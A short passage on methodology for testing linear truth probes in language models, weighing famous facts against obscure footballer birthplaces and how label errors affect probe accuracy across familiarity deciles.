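The problems with filters are a good reason to use simple facts, as Marks and Tegmark did. If a probe fails on "The city of Paris is in France", the model is unlikely to be ignorant of the fact. A failure on the birthplace of an obscure footballer is harder to interpret, because the model may not know the answer, the filter may have let through a guess, or the database may be wrong.

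Label errors alone could look like an effect of familiarity. Paris's location is easy to check, but the only source for a minor footballer's birthplace may be a Wikidata entry that no one has reviewed. If 5% of the labels in the bottom decile are wrong, a perfect probe will score 95% there. That 5-point loss is about the smallest difference that can be detected with 400 statements per decile.

Famous facts are therefore better for testing whether a model has a linear representation of truth at all. They also let researchers test whether a probe is detecting association instead of truth without using obscure subjects, since negated statements and closely associated false objects work well with famous people. Researchers need the birthplace dataset if they want to use a probe on a model's statements about people, places and companies in general, most of which are far less famous than Paris.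 They could start with the top decile, where the model's knowledge is easy to check, and move to lower deciles only while the model passes the filters often enough to leave a usable sample.
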